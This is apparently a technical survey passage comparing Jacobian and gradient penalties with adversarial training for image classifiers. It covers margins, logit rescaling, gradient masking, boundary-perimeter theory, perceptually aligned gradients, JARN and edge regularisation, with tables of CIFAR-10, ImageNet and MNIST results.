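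The effort of tuning is harder to quantify. For adversarial training, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could adopt a recipe that others had already refined. For the penalty, they halved the learning rate, raised the starting rate of the warm-up from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and chose the weights of the two loss terms. These weights were 0.8 and 1.2 for the Swin-B, which corresponds to a first-order budget of 6/255, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the ResNet-50, which corresponds to 4/255. Adversarial training also has settings to choose, and both methods needed a gradual start. Over the first five epochs, the adversarial training recipe increased the size of the attack steps, and the regularisation recipe increased the weight of the penalty.

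Similar difficulties appear on much easier data. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a regularised objective, which needed more fine-tuning on MNIST than the ordinary loss. With standard fixed settings, robustness improved but clean accuracy fell by one to two points. The remedy was to readjust the penalty's weight at every update to keep the penalty and the ordinary loss at roughly the same scale.

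## Decision boundaries and margins

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack at one perturbation size. The margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, is the smallest perturbation that can change that image's label. The margin depends on how far the correct class's score leads the others and how quickly a perturbation can shrink that lead. A Jacobian penalty slows the shrinking, but it may also reduce the lead by the same proportion, leaving the margin unchanged.

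### The first-order margin

Let m_k(x) = z_c − z_k be the lead of the correct class c over a rival class k. The boundary between them is where m_k is zero. For a small change δ,

m_k(x + δ) ≈ m_k(x) + ∇m_k(x)·δ

A change of L2 length t can lower the lead by at most t‖∇m_k‖₂, and it does so when δ points directly against the gradient. The lead therefore reaches zero at

t = m_k(x) / ‖∇m_k(x)‖₂

The margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. Jakubovitz and Giryes take the formula from the DeepFool paper and derive it by replacing the boundary with a tangent plane. For an L-infinity attacker, the formula uses the L1 norm of the gradient instead of the L2 norm.

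The nearest decision boundary is not necessarily the one with the runner-up class. If the predicted class leads the runner-up by 1 and that lead can shrink by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary between them is 0.2 away. If it leads a third class by 3 but that lead can shrink by 30 per unit, that boundary is only 0.1 away.

The section on penalties gave a lower bound on the first-order margin, which is the smallest lead divided by √2‖J‖_F. A small Jacobian therefore guarantees a large first-order margin if the lead is large, but a large Jacobian does not imply a small margin. For example, if the rows of J are (10, 1) and (10, 0), their difference has length 1, so a lead of 1 gives a distance of 1 to the boundary, while the bound gives 0.05. The Frobenius penalty also penalises the steep slope that the two logits share, even though this slope affects neither the decision nor the softmax probabilities.

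The formula also uses only the slope at x, whereas the true distance depends on the slopes all the way to the boundary. In Jakubovitz and Giryes' MNIST networks, adversarial training left the average Frobenius norm almost unchanged at clean images (0.140 without a defence, 0.141 with it), but reduced it from 0.188 to 0.143 at the images DeepFool had pushed to the boundary. This was the weak form of adversarial training described earlier, and it lengthened the DeepFool distance by only 8%.

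The Jacobian penalty cut the Jacobian norm to a third or less on both sets of images but increased the distance to the decision boundary by only about two thirds, so the top class's lead over the runner-up probably shrank too.

### Dividing the logits by ten

Rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundaries. In the linear example from the first section, dividing the logits by 10 reduces the lead from 1 to 0.1 and the squared Frobenius norm by a factor of 100, but the margin is still 1/5.

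Cross-entropy resists this shrinkage because it rewards confidence. Here the correct class's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.525 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.644. To see how far the resistance goes, multiply the original logits by a factor s and choose the s that minimises the loss plus λ‖J‖_F². If the whole score is in one logit, the squared norm is 25s², and the best s satisfies

1 − p_c = 50λs

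The left side is the pull of cross-entropy towards larger logits, and the right side is the push of the penalty towards smaller ones.

| λ | Best s | Probability of the correct class | Squared Frobenius norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.980 | 383 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 2.13 | 0.894 | 113 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 11.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

The penalty falls about 1,700-fold across the table, but robustness does not improve. The cross-entropy gradient never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude in this example, so a large enough λ can make the logits arbitrarily small, though never zero.

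A penalty increases the margin when training can also change the direction of w. Among all weight vectors that give a lead of 1 at x = (1, 0.5), the shortest is (0.8, 0.4), and its margin is 1.12 instead of 0.2. Hoffman and colleagues note that for linear models the Jacobian penalty is exactly the L2 penalty on weights, a standard way to widen margins. Only cross-entropy changes the direction of w, and the penalty keeps its gradient from vanishing by holding p_c below one. In a real network, thousands of other pictures restrict how the boundary can move, while shrinking the logits does not reduce accuracy.

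Adversarial training depends on the margin more directly, because it requires the correct class to have the largest logit throughout the ball. In the linear example with an L2 budget ε, the worst lead is 1 − 5ε, and multiplying the logits by s changes it to s(1 − 5ε). At ε = 0.3 the worst lead is −0.5 and the worst loss is 0.974. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers this loss to 0.718, but getting it below log 2 (0.693) requires moving the boundary more than 0.3 away. Once the margin exceeds ε, larger logits reduce the worst loss, so adversarial training favours a larger Jacobian if the boundary stays in place.

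### Smaller gradients in a less robust network

Le and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 includes a case in which gradient size does not correspond to robustness. They measured the average absolute derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input, on clean images and after increasing numbers of PGD steps. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is a form of adversarial training that also penalises the distance between clean and perturbed logits.

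| Training | Clean | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.5492 | 0.4894 | 0.4900 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0105 | 0.0149 | 0.0272 | 0.0370 |
| PGD training | 0.0158 | 0.0232 | 0.0420 | 0.0586 |
| ALP | 0.0118 | 0.0161 | 0.0249 | 0.0332 |
| TRADES | 0.0045 | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0090 |

The penalised network's gradients are about two thirds as large as the PGD-trained network's at every stage, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack is less than half as high. Gradient size doesn't reliably predict robustness even among adversarially trained networks. The networks trained with ALP and PGD are almost equally robust, but after 20 steps the ALP network's gradients are 57% as large as the PGD network's.

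The choice of norm cannot explain the disagreement, since absolute derivatives are the right measure for an L-infinity attacker. If the figures are averages per pixel value, as Le and colleagues' caption suggests, then to first order, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 would raise the loss by about 1.0 in the penalised network and 1.5 in the PGD-trained one. By that estimate, an attack should harm the penalised network less.

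One hypothesis is that the penalised network has smaller logits overall. Its loss would then rise more slowly, but a smaller rise would be enough to change the label. With two classes, the label changes when the loss reaches 0.693. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 starts with a loss of 0.051, which must rise by 0.64 to change the label. A network that gives it 0.6 starts at 0.511, which must rise by only 0.18. A smaller perturbation can therefore change the second network's label, even if its gradients are much smaller.

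Hidden curvature is the main alternative explanation. The table offers little support for it, because from clean pictures to 20 steps the gradients grow by similar factors, 3.5 in the penalised network and 3.7 in the PGD-trained one. But these gradients depend on both the Jacobian and the errors in probability, so the Jacobian could still grow by different amounts in the two networks. Dividing each picture's lead by the L1 norm of the lead's gradient would test the scale hypothesis, because this ratio does not depend on the size of the logits. The hypothesis would be wrong if the penalised network had the larger ratio as well.

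### Do small gradients weaken the attacker?

Le and colleagues interpret their measurements differently, arguing that attacks on a network with smaller input gradients produce weaker perturbations. But PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, as their own formula shows, so every pixel value with a non-zero derivative moves by the full 2/255 per step, however small that derivative is. In the linear example, dividing the logits by 10 changes the gradient from (−0.81, 1.08) to (−0.14, 0.19) but leaves the FGSM step unchanged. L2 versions of PGD usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length, so its original size doesn't affect the step there either.

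A small gradient limits how much the loss rises per step, but this limit is a property of the network's response and raises the question of scale again. A small gradient weakens the attack itself only when rounding errors destroy the signs of the gradient's components, as in the first section's example of gradient masking.

Hoffman and colleagues encountered this exception when they tried defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature. They trained at a temperature of 100. The network appeared robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, which makes the softmax inputs 100 times larger, but it was fragile when they attacked it at 100. Its decision boundaries were the same in both tests. Le and colleagues' penalised network showed no such masking.

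### Pictures of the boundary

Hoffman and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries of small MNIST networks. They took a random plane through a test image in the 784-dimensional input space, coloured each point by its predicted class, and drew a circle centred on the image that reached the nearest boundary in the plane.

Without regularisation, the region around the image had ragged edges. Weight decay smoothed the edges but did not reliably enlarge the region, while the Jacobian penalty pushed the edges outwards. Plots with other test images and training seeds looked similar. Le and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their CIFAR-10 network, and the circle was larger with the Jacobian penalty than without it. They did not plot an adversarially trained network, so the plots cannot show whether adversarial training or the Jacobian penalty moves the boundary further.

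A random plane also misses most of the directions an attacker can use. Suppose the boundary is flat. A random plane will almost never contain the shortest path from the image to the boundary, and the nearest boundary point within the plane is typically √(D/2) times as far away as the nearest one overall, where D is the number of input values. That factor is about 20 for MNIST and 39 for CIFAR-10. The circles therefore reflect robustness to random noise more than to adversarial examples, and a defence could enlarge them without moving the closest boundary point.

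Hoffman and colleagues made a second set of plots on planes containing adversarial directions. Each plane passed through the test image and two FGSM examples, one made on an undefended network and the other on a network defended with both the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. The examples made on the undefended network did not fool the defended one. This is a weak test, because an attacker would normally target the defended network itself.

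Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that the Jacobian penalty changes the decision boundary's shape as well as its distance from the input. Earlier work had found that boundaries with positive curvature make a network more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool it on many images. Jakubovitz and Giryes derive an upper limit of ‖J‖_F²‖x‖₂² on this curvature, so a smaller Jacobian should help limit it.

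The derivation replaces the matrix of second derivatives of each logit with the outer product of that logit's gradient with itself. This is hard to justify in a ReLU network, where the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere but the outer product is not. The limit also depends on the scale of the logits, even though the boundary does not. Dividing the logits by 10 makes the limit 100 times smaller.

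### Adversarial training as a penalty on boundary length

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) describes the whole decision boundary, whereas a margin describes it only near one picture. The paper considers two classes, 0 and 1, and lets the classifier assign label 1 to any region A of the input space, whether or not a particular network could represent A.

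As in TRADES, the robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the boundary error that an attacker adds. Bungert and colleagues interpret the boundary error geometrically. The vulnerable inputs form a strip along the boundary, and for small ε the share of the data in it is roughly ε times the boundary's length, where stretches with more data count for more. Dividing the strip's share by ε gives what they call a nonlocal perimeter, and adversarial training minimises

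ordinary error + ε · nonlocal perimeter

This equality is exact for every ε because the nonlocal perimeter measures the actual strip. When the input has more than two values, "length" means area or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Suppose class 1 fills a disc of radius 1, class 0 surrounds it, and the data are equally dense everywhere. An attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.1. A classifier that follows the true edge makes no ordinary errors, but the attacker can change the label of every input between radius 0.9 and radius 1.1, which gives a robust error of 1.26, measured as an area. If the classifier's disc has a radius of 0.9 instead, no class-0 input is vulnerable, but every class-1 input beyond radius 0.8 is either misclassified or vulnerable, an area of 1.13. Adversarial training therefore leads to the smaller disc, which has a shorter edge and so less area within ε of it.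 The robust error falls by only a tenth, while the classifier now gets 19% of class 1 wrong without any attack. At ε = 0.5, no disc has a lower robust error than assigning label 0 to everything.

Rescaling the logits cannot reduce a penalty on boundary length. Bungert and colleagues show that their problem is equivalent to one in which the output varies continuously between 0 and 1 and the penalty is a nonlocal total variation, which measures how much the output changes over the input space. Along a line that crosses the boundary once, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ordinary total variation is 1 whether the rise is gentle or steep. By contrast, shrinking the logits tenfold reduces their squared slope 100-fold.

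A Bayes classifier assigns each input to its more probable class, and no classifier has a lower ordinary error. Where the classes are equally probable, or where there are no data, several boundaries can achieve this minimum error. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that, under some conditions, adversarial training converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as the budget ε goes to zero.

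### How far the boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far adversarial training with attack budget ε moves the decision boundary from that of the Bayes classifier. The distance used is the largest from any point in one classifier's region to the other classifier's region, within a bounded part of the input space. It is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary has corners. The result holds for attacks in any norm, but requires the difference between the class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

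For smooth boundaries and L2 attacks, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Moving a piece of the boundary outwards makes some class-1 inputs safe at the inner edge of the vulnerable strip and exposes some class-0 inputs at the outer edge. At the optimum, the gain and the loss are equal.
2. If the boundary bulges outwards, the outer edge is longer than the inner one, so class 0 has more influence on the balance. This is why the disc shrank.
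3. At the point of the adversarial region farthest from the Bayes region, the boundary cannot bend inwards sharply. The balance then requires class 1 to be almost as dense there as class 0, with a shortfall of at most a constant times ε.
4. Outside the Bayes region, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to distance, so the farthest point can be only a constant times ε away.

Theorists had previously found that robustness and accuracy can be incompatible for linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers whose boundaries can take any shape can have both when the perturbation budget is small. However, a small shift in the boundary can cause many errors. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, reducing the radius of a ball by 0.1% removes about 95% of its volume.

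An earlier bound by two of the three authors was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 this factor is 0.999, so the bound hardly depends on ε. The new rates do not have this problem, but the constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to d, which matters for inputs this large. For a finite training set, the theorem requires at least about ε^(−3d/2) examples. For CIFAR-10 at the same ε, that number has nearly 7,000 digits, while the dataset has 60,000 images.

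The theory also covers only two classes and counts errors instead of using cross-entropy. Morris and colleagues hope their estimate for boundaries with corners will help extend the theory to more classes, where several regions meet at a point.

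## What input gradients show about the features a model uses

Unlike a picture's margin, the direction of the input gradient gives some information about which parts of the picture the decision depends on. Each row of the Jacobian J has one entry per pixel value, so a developer can display the row as a picture, called a saliency map. The map is brightest where a small change would alter the class score most. Some researchers keep the signs of the derivatives, and others plot only their absolute size.

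Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in the same way in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other features that people notice, even with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

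Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets about 8 times those used in training on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on a simplified ImageNet. Attacking an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original picture, while attacking a robust one often produced something that looked like another class. This is evidence against gradient masking, because following the robust network's gradient changed what the picture appeared to show.

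The effect also occurs with defences other than adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Helland and VanHoudnos found a weaker form with derivative penalties. They started from random noise and changed it for 2,048 steps towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, with no limit on the total change. Networks with a gradient penalty produced recognisable parts, such as tyres, antlers or a mast, and those with a weighted Jacobian penalty produced scattered versions of these parts. Networks trained with FGSM and PGD produced more complete objects. The penalised networks were also less robust, so the difference may reflect the strength of the defence rather than its type.

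Recognisable gradients can still reflect features that accompany an object but are not part of it. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that images pushed towards the horse class often acquired a rider, as about a fifth of CIFAR-10's training pictures of horses have one. Most of this evidence is also visual. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about agreement with human vision rest mainly on such visualisations and that testing them properly would require human subjects.

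### Why robust linear models have image-like gradients

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance with a linear two-class model whose score is w·x, with no constant term. The gradient is w at every input, and the L2 margin is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. For a given picture, the margin is largest when the two are parallel. In the two-dimensional example, w = (3, −4) is at 80° to x = (1, 0.5). The weight vector (0.8, 0.4), whose margin is more than five times as large, is exactly parallel to x.

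Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of a gradient g with an image x as |x·g| / ‖g‖. Rescaling the logits does not change the alignment, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

The argument extends to some non-linear networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles every logit, and each logit then equals the product of x with its own gradient. The first-order margin is therefore exactly the alignment of the gradient of the lead over the nearest rival class. Biases add a term β to the lead, which is constant within each linear region, and the equality becomes an upper bound:

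first-order margin ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖

A large margin thus requires strong alignment or a large bias term, but strong alignment does not guarantee a large margin. For example, if the gradient has length 1, x·g = 1 and β = −0.95, the alignment is 1 but the margin is only 0.05.

Etmann and colleagues tested the theory by training a series of networks, each with a larger weight on the squared gradient penalty. On ImageNet, the median alignment of a ResNet-50 rose with the median distance to the adversarial examples that three attacks found. Within any one network, however, alignment and first-order margin were not visibly correlated across images. On MNIST, by contrast, alignment and first-order margin correlated closely from image to image, but the median alignment stopped rising in the most robust networks, where the bias terms accounted for more of the lead.

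Etmann and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to the networks' non-linearity, which the penalty seems to reduce. In the upper bound, the alignment term's share rose from less than 0.55 to almost 0.85 as robustness increased. They also found that x·g was positive about as often as it was negative, so the median alignment only measured how widely these products were spread, which is quite different from what people mean by resemblance. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded. Subtracting the average colour from every picture changes x, and therefore the alignment, without changing the content.

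### Edges, mistakes and the green channel

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradients with the edges in a picture instead of the picture itself. They measured edge strength at each pixel by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical rates of change. For each picture, they then correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the gradient's absolute size across all pixels. The table gives averages for the Swin Transformer over 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

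| Training | Saliency map and edges | Loss-input gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | +0.56 | +0.57 |

The ordinary network's gradients tend to be larger in flat regions than at edges, so they are not pure noise. Both defences reverse this pattern to the same degree. The correlation between gradients and edges varies from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think it understates the relationship, because the edge filter also picks up irrelevant objects. The two defences have the same correlations but differ by about 4.5 points under AutoAttack, so edge alignment cannot account for the gap.

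The two networks do differ in other ways. For these comparisons, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the penalised network with a weight of 1.4. On clean pictures that it misclassified, the adversarially trained network almost always had large loss-input gradients, while the penalised network often had small ones. High confidence cannot explain the small gradients, because when a network is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so p − y is never close to zero. The logit differences must therefore change slowly around many of the penalised network's mistakes. The penalty applies to every training picture, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, so it may flatten the network even where there is no correct prediction to preserve.

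The adversarially trained network's gradients also had more entries very close to zero, although their average size was slightly larger. Almost all of this difference came from the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest a link with digital cameras, whose sensors usually sample green more densely than red or blue, but they could not test this without unprocessed photographs. They tried to copy this property of adversarial training by doubling the penalty on the green channel, but clean accuracy fell from 77.74% to 77.38% and robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

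### Robust and non-robust features

If ordinary networks do not rely mainly on edges, they must use something else that predicts the label. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which the most accurate classifier must rely on features that an attacker can easily reverse. The correct label is +1 or −1, and one input value, x₁, equals it in 95% of cases. Each of the d other values is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

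With d = 900 and η = 0.1, each weak value is almost useless alone, but their mean is on average 0.1 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.2 shifts the mean to 0.1 on the wrong side, on average, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on such data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

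The accurate classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 900 weak values, while the robust classifier's gradient lies entirely on x₁. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar contrast in linear models that told handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary model gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained model gave them no weight. When they trained a model on the well-correlated pixels alone, it was robust without adversarial training.

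Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image collections contain many brittle features, which are useful but non-robust. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation. In Helland and VanHoudnos's summary of the hypothesis, adversarial training restricts a classifier to learning features that people are more likely to recognise.

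In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training picture a new label and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network predicted that label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed pictures with the new labels. Nearly all of these pictures look mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in unaltered pictures.

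Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that not all adversarial examples depend on non-robust features. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Such perturbations exploit flaws specific to one network. The two results are compatible, since a network can have its own flaws and also use non-robust features that are present in the data. Together they suggest that removing those features from the data would not remove every adversarial example.

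### Do image-like gradients cause robustness?

Robustness may make input gradients resemble images, as in the linear model. Gradients that resemble images could also make a network robust, or a smoother network could have both properties without either causing the other.

A more robust network does not always have more recognisable gradients. Helland and VanHoudnos trained a network using TRADES with a weight of 10,000, and it labelled every picture a ship. No attack can change that answer, so the network is robust, but pushing noise towards any class produced nothing recognisable. At the usual weight of 6, TRADES gave a more robust network than PGD training but less recognisable images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, similarly found that perceptual alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and declines as robustness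 increases further.

A direct test of the reverse influence is to train a network to have image-like gradients and then attack it. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, did this with a method called JARN. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Chan and colleagues use the word "Jacobian" for the loss-input gradient. Each training step works as follows:

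1. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to the training picture, then compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the input.
2. Pass the gradient through a small adaptor layer that converts its values to the range of an image.
3. Ask the discriminator whether the result is a real training picture.
4. Update the classifier to lower the ordinary loss and to fool the discriminator. The adaptor also learns to fool it, and every 20 steps on CIFAR-10 the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

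Chan and colleagues used JARN for only the last quarter of training, which gave about the same robustness as using it throughout. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Squared gradient penalty | 95.7% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
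| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN with FGSM training | 84.8% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

JARN's accuracy falls by almost half each time the number of attack steps doubles, whereas PGD training loses only 1.4 points between 10 and 20 steps. Chan and colleagues stopped at 20 steps, where JARN's accuracy was 15.5%. By the checks in the first section, the attack had not converged, so JARN's true robust accuracy is probably well below that figure. Training with uniform noise alone gives about half of JARN's accuracy at 20 steps.

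Chan and colleagues report, as evidence against gradient masking, that adversarial examples made on other networks reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did. But examples made on a separately trained JARN network reduced accuracy to 17.4%, almost as low as the direct attack did. This is consistent with the direct attack having stopped too early. They did not run a gradient-free attack.

"Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness" concludes that image-like gradients protect better than small ones, because JARN outperformed the squared gradient penalty. But the network trained with that penalty had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one and no robustness, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair comparison.

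The theoretical argument for JARN also has a gap. Chan and colleagues prove that the discriminator's task becomes impossible if the adapted gradient equals the input image, and then cite a bound from Etmann and colleagues. But that is an upper bound on the margin, so raising it need not raise the margin itself. A gradient that looked like a different training image could also fool the discriminator just as well.

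JARN also does not separate the appearance of the gradient from its size. In plots of the loss around a picture, the JARN network's loss was about a tenth of the ordinary network's. Chan and colleagues suggest that requiring image-like gradients leaves an attacker fewer ways to raise the loss. The training may therefore have worked by making the loss less steep.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to make the gradient of each class score match images representative of that class. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

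### Edge regularisation

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a stronger result on full ImageNet by training input gradients to match the edges in each image. For each training image, their method picks a class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigns higher probability, and computes the input gradient of that class's logit. It then adds a loss that decreases as the cosine similarity between this gradient and the image's edge-strength map increases.

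After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The latter is about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, though the method uses neither attacks nor an explicit penalty on gradient size. AutoAttack is much stronger than the attack used against JARN and includes a gradient-free part, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard the result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

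That conclusion may be too strong, because the training could still have reduced gradient size indirectly. A cosine does not depend on a gradient's length, but one way to raise it is to shrink the part of the gradient at right angles to the edge map, which also shortens the gradient. Suppose a class gradient has a component of length 1 along the edge map and one of length 10 at right angles to it. Its cosine with the map is 0.10 and its length is 10.05. Reducing the second component to 1 raises the cosine to 0.71 and shortens the gradient to 1.41. Gradient sizes for this network would show whether this happened, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report them.

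Etmann and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem in 2019. They proposed increasing alignment by penalising

‖x‖²‖∇zᵢ‖² − (x·∇zᵢ)²

and warned that the first term also penalises the size of the gradient. In the two-dimensional example, halving w cuts this penalty from 30.25 to 7.56, although the angle between w and x stays the same. The cosine loss avoids this direct effect, but not the indirect one.

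The edge map is also the same whichever class the method picks, so training pulls the gradients of all the likely classes towards one direction. The part these gradients share cancels in the differences between logits. This could protect the network by making its logits rise and fall together, even if no individual class gradient became smaller.

The measured correlations are consistent with such cancellation. In the edge-regularised network, the correlation with edges was +0.61 for the saliency map but only +0.39 for the loss-input gradient, which is built from differences between class gradients. For the other two defences, the two correlations were nearly equal.

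Two variants of the method failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss-input gradient with the edges, the cosine loss had not improved after 27 epochs. When they aligned the saliency map, which contains only absolute values, training succeeded and the map looked like the picture, but the network was not robust, so an image-like saliency map is not enough for robustness. The signs of the gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Because the map omits signs, the class gradients can also have different signs at the same pixel, so they need not cancel.

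A useful control would align the class gradients with the edges of an unrelated picture. This would keep the shared direction and the smooth target but remove the resemblance to the input. If the network were still robust, the resemblance could not be the cause.

### Which features a gradient penalty may leave in use

Even a gradient penalty that makes a network robust may not stop it from using irrelevant parts of the picture. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue this by treating the logits as descriptions of how likely different pictures are. Up to constants, they set

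log p(x, class i) = zᵢ

log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the score zᵢ is the gradient of the log density of pictures within class i. Penalising this gradient at pictures of class i smooths only that density, so features that affect the scores of other classes can remain in use. Yang and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of log p(x), the log density of pictures in general. This gradient equals Jᵀp, the average of all the class gradients, weighted by the class probabilities.

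Their argument applies to a penalty on the logit of one class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalise the loss-input gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), which involves every class because it equals Jᵀp minus the gradient of the correct logit. A Frobenius penalty on J penalises each class's gradient separately.

In principle, a network could reduce the penalty of Yang and colleagues to zero without changing any of its decisions. Subtracting log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) from every logit makes log p(x) constant, so the penalty becomes zero, but all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Any benefit from the penalty must therefore come from how training proceeds in practice.

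Yang and colleagues tested their method on BlockMNIST, where each picture contains a handwritten digit and a meaningless block placed at random above or below it. They measured feature leakage (lower is better), which is how much influence on the prediction an attribution method assigns to the block.

| Training | Feature leakage | Clean | L2 PGD-20 | L-infinity PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
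| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| FGSM training | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The gradient penalty made the network more robust but reduced leakage by only about 5%. PGD training reduced leakage by 37% and kept nearly all the clean accuracy, while the density penalty reduced it by 38% but lost six points of clean accuracy. The comparison suggests that resisting small changes and ignoring irrelevant features are separate properties. The robustness figures are less certain because they come from a 20-step PGD attack with no gradient-free check.

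Ilyas and colleagues use "non-robust feature" to mean a feature that predicts the label but is brittle, whereas Yang and colleagues use it to mean a feature whose influence varies between pictures or classes. The meaningless block does not predict the label, so it is not a non-robust feature in the first sense. Yang and colleagues' result therefore does not show that models trained with gradient penalties still use predictive but brittle features.

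On photographs, the gradient penalty sometimes suppressed a misleading feature. In a set of celebrity portraits where blond hair is much more common among women, networks tend to use gender to predict hair colour. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group the network classifies least well, was 49.9% with ordinary training, 82.7% with the gradient penalty and 85.6% with the density penalty, and the last two figures are within each other's margin of variation. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the gradient penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, and the density penalty left it almost unchanged at 63.8%.

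## Hidden-layer representations

Input gradients describe how the output responds to each pixel, but they skip the layers in between. Write h(x) for the activations of the penultimate layer. The logits are then z = Wh(x) + b, where W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, called the readout. The input Jacobian is therefore a product:

J = W J_h

J_h is the Jacobian of the representation h with respect to the input. A defence can make J small by shrinking W, J_h or both, but it changes h only if it alters the layers before the readout.

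### How to compare two representations

Two separately trained networks have no matching units, so it is pointless to compare the seventh channel of one with the seventh channel of the other. Researchers compare summaries instead:

| Measure | How researchers compute it |
|---|---|
| Activation size | Average each channel's activation over many pictures |
| Normalised displacement | Divide the average distance between h(x) and h(x + δ) by the median distance between two clean pictures |
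| Neighbour recovery | Count how often h(x) is among the ten clean representations nearest to h(x + δ) |
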